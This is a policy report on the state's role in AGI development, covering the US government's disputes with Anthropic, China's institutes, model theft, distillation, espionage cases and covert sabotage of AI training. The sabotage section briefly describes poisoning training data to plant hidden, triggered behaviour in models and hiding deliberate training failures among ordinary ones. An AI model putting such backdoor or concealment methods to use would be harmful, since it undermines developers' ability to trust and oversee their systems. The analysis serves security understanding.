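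On 15 October the group adopted its charter, and the charter gave it 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI, Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, and Clayton had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. The group's work does not include training a model or telling companies which models to train.

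On 3 December officials met the six companies, with SpaceX representing Elon Musk's AI business, and set dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controlling its models. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) calls these firm deadlines, but the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says the companies will only "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The accord leaves unclear what would happen to a company that missed a date. The companies hire the auditors and their own boards supervise the work, so the accord is self-regulation with government encouragement.

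The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office is also not an AGI programme, despite its new name. According to The Vanguard USA, it supports a military data platform and the Maven Smart System, which helps military staff analyse intelligence and select targets. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, wants "sovereign Super Intelligence" to give American forces superiority in every domain. In official usage, "Super Intelligence" can simply mean AI, and there is no public evidence that the office is training its own frontier model.

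### How far Washington can command a developer

Two disputes with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are the best evidence of how much control the American government has over a private developer. In the first, the Pentagon punished the company for refusing its terms. In the second, the Commerce Department made the company withdraw its best models.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop these restrictions in February 2026. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under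 two laws, barring its products from Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic challenged both designations and defeated one. On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the designation made under a law about the risk of an "adversary" compromising national security systems. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

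On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a system, so the majority did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to answer researchers, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Officials dropped their claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the majority still thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could, in theory, supply updates.

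This idea of a supply-chain risk is very broad. Every developer trains its models and decides what they will refuse to do, so the same reasoning could apply to any of Anthropic's competitors. An official who feared hidden sabotage might welcome that breadth, but it also lets the Pentagon exclude a company over an open disagreement about a contract.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to the rehearing. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according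 to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon was able to stop buying from Anthropic but did not get the terms it wanted, and the company could evidently manage without Pentagon contracts.

Export law gave the government more control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company abruptly disabled both. The models used the same underlying technology, but Fable was for the general public, while Mythos was for specialised users and had fewer restrictions. On 26 June officials allowed some "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls entirely, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

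Before the controls ended, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on releasing future ones and report malicious activity, according to a letter from the commerce secretary quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but disliked having the government choose his customers.

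Those 18 days are the closest the United States is publicly known to have come to meeting the second condition, because officials told a frontier developer to withhold its results and it complied. But the order restricted access to finished models, and did not put officials in charge of Anthropic's research or let them choose its next training run. The government was acting as a regulator that could block distribution rather than running a programme itself.

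That distinction may not reassure foreign governments. They saw the United States cut off access to a powerful model and then restore it first to selected American organisations. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that the United States would also reserve a private company's AGI for itself.

### China's institutes, money and companies

China's central government has had a national plan for AI since July 2017, when the State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, a committee of the Communist Party's leaders, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This phrase is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also be translated as "general-purpose AI", which could mean little more than systems like ChatGPT. The statement is therefore weaker evidence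 of an AGI programme than the usual translation suggests. In May 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to promote the same technology.

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the clearest case of a state-backed institute pursuing AGI. It opened in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry, under Song-Chun Zhu, who had left a professorship in Los Angeles. In 2023 Zhu urged the government to give AGI the importance it once gave to "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite. There is no public sign of a national AGI programme on that scale.

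Zhu also doubts that large language models will lead to AGI. He wants machines that learn from little data and have their own values and goals, and in 2024 BIGAI presented Tong Tong, a simulated child that explores a virtual home. This research needs much less compute than training the largest language models, so BIGAI does not meet the third condition, partly by choice. If Zhu is right, that condition is the wrong one, and foreign governments that look for AGI programmes by counting chips would miss his.

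The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, or BAAI, took the opposite approach. It opened in 2018, also with backing from the city and the science ministry. In 2021 it presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion weights, then one of the largest in the world, and its leaders described large models as a path to AGI. Private companies, some led by researchers who worked on Wu Dao, have since taken over the most expensive work. The United States put BAAI on a trade blacklist in March 2025, which made it harder for the academy to get American chips.

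China's public funding figures need the same care as the Genesis Mission's. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund with capital of about 60 billion yuan (a little over $8 billion), which they committed to pay in over time. Two months later officials announced a venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. They hoped it would attract 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, but that total is not a commitment. Alibaba, a private company, said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than six times the capital of the state's AI fund.

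China's total computing power is, in theory, large enough for a frontier training run. The industry ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops in mid-2025, or 7.88 × 10^20 operations a second. At 40 per cent efficiency, a training run of 10^26 operations would take less than four days. But this capacity is spread over many data centres with different chips, and other customers are using it. To use it for such a run, the state would have to concentrate much of it in a few places for one developer, and there is no public evidence that it has done so.

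DeepSeek, the best-known of the private developers, grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that its goal is AGI. He said in 2024 that his problem was American restrictions on chips, not a lack of money. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, training used 14.8 trillion tokens, and each token passed through 37 billion of the model's weights. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token, the training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of 10^26. DeepSeek's newer models may have needed much more.

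The Chinese government probably has more power over its companies than the US government has over American ones. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Chinese law also requires organisations to assist intelligence work. The state could therefore quickly turn a private developer into a government project, and the company might be unable to challenge the order in court. These powers are a reason to watch DeepSeek and its competitors, but they do not show that officials already direct the companies' research.

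### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Analysts who think so point to BIGAI, the Politburo's statement and the stated goals of companies such as DeepSeek. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and named superintelligence as the company's eventual aim. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that Chinese scientists are pursuing general AI by several routes, including brain-inspired computing and robots that learn from the physical world. On this view, Americans who look only at large language models may underestimate how serious China's effort is.

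Others think Beijing mainly wants to apply AI. Their best evidence is the "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025. It sets targets for adoption, including the use of AI agents and smart devices across more than 70 per cent of the relevant market by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but no date for building AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. In 2026 even the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had called for a Manhattan Project in 2024, described a Chinese strategy of cheap open models and industrial use.

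The second view is better supported as an account of national policy, because its evidence comes from the government's main plans, while most of the evidence for a race comes from institutes and companies. But the two views are compatible. Officials could spend public money on factories and hospitals while private developers pursued AGI with the government's approval, much as American developers do. The shortage of advanced chips also makes the policy hard to interpret, because a government that cannot equip the largest training runs has good reason to emphasise applications, whether or not it would pursue AGI if it had more chips.

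If the state moved chips from many users to one developer, or leading researchers dropped out of public view to join a closed project, that would be better evidence of a race. Less openness would be a weaker sign, because a developer might limit its models for safety or to keep its best work from competitors. DeepSeek limited its open-source models in December 2026 as global fears about AI safety grew, according to The News International. Such limits would also leave outsiders knowing less about what Chinese models can do.

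### Britain, the European Union and the Gulf

Britain's AI Security Institute is a capable government body for frontier AI, but it tests other developers' models and does not build its own. The country's most powerful public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the machine would need about 530 days to perform 10^26 operations.

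The European Union has announced much larger machines. In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These sums are targets that depend heavily on private investors. One finished gigafactory would have enough chips for a frontier training run, but the Commission wants companies and researchers to share the machines, and it has not told any developer to build AGI with them.

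The Gulf states mostly use their money and energy to host AI developed by others. G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, is building a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which is building data centres and developing Arabic models. An institute in Abu Dhabi trains the Falcon models, though on a much smaller scale than the leading American developers.

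The Gulf governments have much influence over the buildings and the power supply, but OpenAI decides what to train, and the US government can refuse export licences for the chips. An American developer that moves part of its work to the Gulf therefore depends on both the US government and the host government. It also puts expensive hardware in a region where attackers have already struck data centres.

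## Theft of models, methods and plans

The most valuable products of an AGI programme are files and ideas, so a rival that cannot afford to match the programme may try to copy them. How much the rival gains depends on what it steals and what it already has.

### What a thief gets

| Stolen asset | What it gives the thief | How quickly it loses value | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
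| Weights | A working copy of one model | Within months, as the developer brings out better models | Chips and electricity to run the model, and far more of both to train a successor |
| Algorithmic methods | Better models for the same compute, and fewer failed experiments | In months to a few years, as others discover or publish them | Compute, data and researchers who understand the methods |
| Training data | Material that took years of collecting, cleaning and expert work | Slowly | Compute and methods |
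| Hardware designs | Plans for chips, or for making thousands of chips work together | In a few years, as new generations of chips arrive | Engineers, and for the chips an advanced factory |
| Knowledge of progress | Better decisions about what to copy, what to spend and whether to attack | In weeks or months | Analysts who can interpret it and leaders who believe them |

The times in the table are rough estimates. Weights are the only item a thief can use almost immediately. The thief can run them in secret, remove the model's safeguards with further training, and look for weaknesses in the version the developer's customers still use.

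Stolen methods usually stay useful longer than stolen weights, and they suit a thief that is short of chips. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, about every eight months, better methods halve the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. At that rate, a twelve-month lead in methods is equivalent to having 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, times as much compute. But some of the knowledge is hard to steal because it is researchers' judgement about which experiments to try and how to rescue a failing training run. The Soviet atomic bomb programme had the same difficulty, since its engineers still had to make the stolen designs work.

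### A stolen model without enough chips

Suppose a state is twelve months behind the leader and steals the weights of the leader's best model. All the numbers in this example are assumptions:

- Without the theft, the thief would match each of the leader's models twelve months later.
- The thief has a tenth of the leader's compute. The leader can run a million copies of its best model at once, so the thief can run 100,000.
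- The leader trains its next model in three months, using half its compute.
- Training time depends only on compute, and the stolen model runs on the thief's chips from the first day.

The theft immediately closes the twelve-month gap between their best models. The thief can do only a tenth as much work with the model, but the 100,000 copies it can run may be enough to design a weapon or search software for flaws.

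The thief will struggle to improve on what it stole. A training run that takes the leader three months on half its compute would take the thief 15 months, because half the leader's compute is five times the thief's total. The thief would have matched the new model in that time anyway, and the training would leave it no chips to run the stolen one. If it kept half its chips for running the stolen model, the training would take 30 months. If it had also stolen a method that halved the computation, it could finish in seven and a half months using all its chips.

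Stealing only the weights therefore gives the thief up to a year's use of a better model, and the gap then grows again by a month every month. The thief might keep up better if the stolen model sped up its own research. Employees told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their laboratory's code by February 2025. The thief could also slow the leader through sabotage after the theft. National security specialists told the Harrises about a similar sequence, in which China would copy a nearly finished superintelligence, secretly obstruct the laboratory building it, and give the stolen work to Chinese companies to complete.

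### Recruited and planted staff

An intelligence service can bribe or threaten someone who already works on a programme, or help a loyal person get a job there. Employees may also steal on their own and look for a buyer later. The copying looks much the same in each case, so proving that a theft occurred does not establish that a government was behind it.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that turns thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The alleged theft involved hardware designs and engineering methods, not a finished model.

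Within months of Ding's first uploads, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and circulated a document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports a further allegation that an intern used Ding's Google identity card to make Ding appear to be at work while he was promoting Zhisuan in China.

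In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions but overturned all seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai until late 2023, months after the last upload.

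On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Officials can impose sanctions without proving their case to a jury, so the sanctions do not restore the finding that the judge rejected. The courts have established that Ding stole Google's secrets, but not that he did it for the Chinese state.

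On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The US Department of Justice announced the arrest four days later in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The case has not reached trial. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

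Prosecutors told the court on 23 November that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, and a photograph of a confidential partnership document on his phone. They said he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while making the recordings, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government.

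The charge is much narrower than these allegations. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan only with intercepting conversations, not with economic espionage or the theft of trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors acknowledged in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, although one of them later told the court that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi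 engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

Senior officials had been less cautious. Frudd reported for The Epoch Times that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said three days after the announcement that the incident showed how far people would go to overtake the United States in AI or stay close to it. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. If the allegations are true, he mainly collected information about the company's plans and progress. A foreign government could have used that information, but there is no public evidence that one received it.

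### Intruders and suppliers

Spies can also break into a programme's network from outside. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

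No public evidence links a government to the intrusion, and there is no known prosecution. The executives' belief that no government was involved is not strong evidence, since they never asked the FBI to investigate. The intruder failed to reach the models, but the theft may have mattered more than that suggests, because researchers' discussions can reveal methods that stay useful after a model is out of date.

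Thieves can also reach a programme through its suppliers. Cloud companies, software vendors and contractors often hold a programme's data or have access to its systems, and the programme cannot check everything they do. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft cryptographic key to read the email of senior American officials. The key was Microsoft's, so the officials' departments could have done little to protect it. A frontier developer that rents computing power from a cloud company takes a similar risk.

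### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that distils a model acquires some of its behaviour but not its weights, and still has to build a capable model of its own to train on the answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The exchanges focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic said it had identified the campaigns from internet addresses, request data and signs of shared infrastructure that differed from normal customer traffic. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, had "high confidence" in the finding, according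 to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. He called the Chinese companies' gains "substantial" but could not say exactly how large they were. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot check most of its data.

The exchanges contained far less text than a full training run uses. Assuming each one yielded 1,000 tokens, they totalled 16 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 900 times as many. The exchanges could not have supplied a frontier model's general knowledge, but they could have helped a lot in the second stage of training. Klein himself said that advanced chips still mattered.

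In 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had accused. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, calls distillation the core of all six companies' development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, though that would not mean it directed the companies.

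The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, more than half a year before either American model came out. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic now attributes distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but the published figures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

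People disagree about whether distillation is theft. American developers point to false accounts, breaches of their terms of use and the money competitors save. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The Chinese government rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them as a pretext to contain Chinese AI.

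Critics reply that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also repeats a claim in the South China Morning Post that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. That comparison is imperfect because Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to use. American developers' conduct also does not excuse a competitor that opens thousands of false accounts.

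Distillation through false accounts breaks a contract and may be fraud. "Theft" is a less accurate word, since the developer supplied the answers and nobody took a copy of the model. It is even less accurate when a company buys records of conversations from other people's legitimate accounts, which Tom's Hardware says foreign developers have also done.

Guards and encrypted storage can protect a model's weights, but they cannot stop customers from distilling the model, which means training a rival model on its answers. A developer can try to detect distillers, and the American agencies also recommend subtly making the answers given to suspected distillers less useful for training. This would be a mild form of sabotage, because the developer would be deliberately corrupting what its rival receives. A secret state programme could avoid the problem by not offering its models to the public.

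### Have spies penetrated every American developer?

In April 2025 the Harrises wrote that all American frontier laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had agents or hackers inside them. They thought other powers had probably penetrated the laboratories too.

Their most serious evidence comes from unnamed laboratory employees, who told them during an earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably seeing everything. A former OpenAI researcher said the company's leaders knew that China had probably got in, but added that he was only guessing what they thought. These remarks are good evidence that some employees had little confidence in their employers' security, but much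 weaker evidence of what spies had taken.

Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the Harrises also heard of one attack on the AI data centre of a large American company, which they did not name, in which the attackers stole intellectual property. The public cases they cite are easier to check but are weaker evidence. Ding stole from Google, but the court did not find that he acted for the Chinese government. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, but OpenAI reported in October 2024 that the attempt had failed.

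OpenAI told TIME that the Harrises' claims about its security "appear outdated". This is weak evidence against those claims, because a company may not know that spies have got in and has reasons to sound confident. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had hacked into Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than those gangs. He is probably right that the developers are vulnerable, but that does not mean spies have penetrated all of them.

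The claim also depends on what "penetrated" means. If it means only that at least one employee secretly works for China, a large company could easily be "almost certainly" penetrated. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of secretly working for China. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, but the chance that five such companies are all penetrated is only about 77 per cent. A single source in the sales department might also never see anything important. A claim that China regularly copies the weights is far stronger and needs different evidence.

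Distillation counts somewhat against the stronger claim, because Chinese companies would have less reason to open thousands of false accounts if they already had the weights of the same models. But an intelligence service might keep stolen weights from commercial companies for fear that the companies' products would reveal the theft. It would be better evidence against the claim if independent investigators with full access to the developers' systems repeatedly found no sign of intrusion. Even they could miss a careful spy, so the claim is hard to disprove.

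China has strong motives to spy on American developers, and it would be surprising if it had no sources in any of them. But the published evidence does not justify saying that it almost certainly has sources in all of them, and there is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights.

### How spying can calm a rival

Spying does not always make a rival more dangerous. A government that cannot see into another country's programme has to guess how close that programme is to success, and cautious officials may assume the worst. Accurate intelligence can correct them, as in 1961, when American satellite photographs helped to dispel fears of a "missile gap".

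Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is within a year of superintelligence. Suppose also that the officials' spies have an 80 per cent chance of finding clear signs if it is, and a 10 per cent chance of reporting such signs by mistake if it is not. The spies will report no signs in 76 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), which should reassure the officials by lowering their estimate to about 5 per cent (0.04 ÷ 0.76). In the other 24 per cent of cases, the reports should alarm them by raising the estimate to about 67 per cent.

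Spying on a rival's programme reassures officials only if they trust what it finds. They may suspect that their spies are watching the wrong building or that the other side is feeding them false reports. The spying can also alarm its target, since an intruder who can read files may be able to corrupt them. Deterring a programme by threatening to sabotage it also depends on spying, because a state must know roughly how far its rival has got before deciding whether to act.

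A programme that keeps everything secret hides its failures as well as its successes, so a rival may overestimate its progress and attack out of fear. The programme's leaders might therefore disclose some test results, or let outsiders verify them, while keeping the weights and methods secret.

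## Covert interference with hardware, data and training

A saboteur who wants to slow a programme without starting a conflict has good reason to make the damage look accidental. Engineers who blame a supplier, a bug or a worn-out chip will repair the fault and carry on, so the saboteur can do the same thing again.

| Stage | What interference could do | What engineers might blame instead |
|---|---|---|
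| Buying equipment | Delay a data centre, or put altered parts inside it | Shortages, shipping, a bad batch |
| Power and cooling | Slow the chips, shut them down or wear them out early | Poor maintenance |
| Training software | Waste computing time or weaken the model | A programmer's mistake |
| Training data | Teach the model errors or a hidden behaviour | Low-quality web pages |
| Training run | Stop the run, or change the weights without stopping it | Defective chips |
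| Finished model | Make the model misbehave when it meets a trigger | An ordinary model error |

Most of the problems a saboteur could cause in hardware, data or training also happen by accident. Confirmed cases of deliberate interference with AI developers are rare, so much of the evidence comes from experiments, accidents and other industries.

### Late and altered equipment

The simplest form of interference is to delay deliveries. In 2025 Harris and Harris expected Chinese suppliers to take increasingly long to deliver generators, transformers and other parts to American data centres, because China would quietly keep them for its own projects. Buyers would blame high demand or shipping trouble. One missing part can hold up everything else. If a site with 100,000 chips opens three months late, the owner loses enough computing time for about three training runs of 10^26 operations.

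A late delivery would be sabotage only if the supplier meant to slow the buyer down, and the buyer could not tell the supplier's intent from the delay alone.

Former counterintelligence and special operations staff also told the Harrises that Chinese entities secretly fund American environmental groups to delay data centres with lawsuits, usually without the groups knowing where the money comes from. The Harrises do not name these sources, and people who live near a gas-powered data centre have many reasons of their own to sue.

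Altered equipment could do more lasting harm. The Harrises worry most about the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature, power and memory. It keeps working when the server is switched off and can read the basic software that starts the machine, so anyone who controls the chip has a lot of control over the server. According to the Harrises, one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of these chips. A compromise at ASPEED could reach many competing developers at once. The Harrises expect that China is already targeting the company, but they give no public evidence that anyone has tampered with its chips.

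They also write that hidden electronics are "known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers. Their source is a story by CBN, a Christian broadcaster. American officials sent a Chinese transformer to a government laboratory for examination in 2019 but have not published the findings.

The evidence for another well-known example is even weaker. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) lists a 2018 attack on the server maker Supermicro among past supply-chain attacks. Bloomberg Businessweek had reported that Chinese agents hid tiny chips on Supermicro's circuit boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

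Three other cases are much better documented. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe American intelligence staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and adding surveillance implants. In September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon because Israel had hidden explosives in them before Hezbollah bought them. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers diverting them to China. Governments do alter equipment before it reaches customers, but there is no public evidence of one doing so to damage an AI programme.

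Power and cooling systems depend on small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers. If an intruder changed the controllers' settings, the chips might overheat and slow down, or shut down to prevent damage. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, worked through such controllers. Lee's closest example from the data-centre industry is a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German power-equipment supplier. Lee writes that the attack affected a data centre's power and operations, but describes the hackers reaching only account and banking data.

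### Corrupted code

Developers build their training software on free packages that outsiders maintain. A specialist with experience of state hacking told the Harrises that several packages used by leading laboratories had been compromised, some by foreign intelligence services and some by accident. The Harrises do not name the packages.

Two public cases show how such an attack might go. In December 2022 somebody got a malicious package into test versions of PyTorch, a software library that AI developers use widely, and it copied files from users' machines. The same access could have let the intruder change users' calculations. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, while investigating why logins took about half a second longer than usual. The person who planted the backdoor had spent more than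 two years winning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the tool, and nobody has publicly established who that person was or who they worked for.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known allegation that someone sabotaged model training concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and involves no foreign state or tampered equipment. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August 2024. In October, after posts about the case spread on Chinese social media, the company confirmed that he had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a model.

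According to TechNode (2024), the posts claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost millions of dollars, and ByteDance called these claims exaggerated. The company also denied reports of more than $10 million in damage, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. It said the intern worked in advertising technology and that its commercial services, including its large language models, were unaffected.

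In November ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode, the company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. He has repeatedly denied this. Legal experts thought the sum matched the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power. A company has little reason to understate its losses when suing for damages, so the $10 million figure was probably too high. There is no publicly known verdict.

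Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* relays a Chinese press report that ByteDance's engineers had trouble finding the source of the disruption. If the company's allegations are true, one intern interfered with a project over two months at a company with some of China's best AI engineers, and a trained saboteur might have continued for longer before being caught.

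### Why sabotage is hard to tell from ordinary failure

ByteDance's records help explain the difficulty. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 38,000 failures with clear error signals and another 6,000 without them, across 778,135 training jobs over three months. That is nearly 500 failures a day. The same symptom can have several causes. An invalid number in the calculations, for example, may come from bad data, a bug or a defective chip. In one case engineers needed more than eight hours of tests to find the faulty machines.

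A saboteur could hide deliberate failures among the ordinary hardware failures of a large training run. Wan and colleagues cite a report by Meta that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours when the company trained large models on 16,000 chips, or roughly 60 times a week. If the failures are independent, the weekly total will typically vary by about eight either way. A saboteur who caused one extra failure a day would add only seven a week, which is within that range. Over a 54-day run, the 54 extra failures would probably stand out, because the expected total is 466 and typically varies by about 22. But the engineers would know only that the machines were failing more often than usual, and would probably suspect the chips first.

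Crashes do limited damage because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints. After a crash they load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since. With a checkpoint every half hour, each crash destroys 15 minutes of work on average, so at Meta's failure rate a developer would lose about two hours a day, plus the time for repairs. ByteDance has built a system that can save a checkpoint after every training step, which cuts the lost work to almost nothing.

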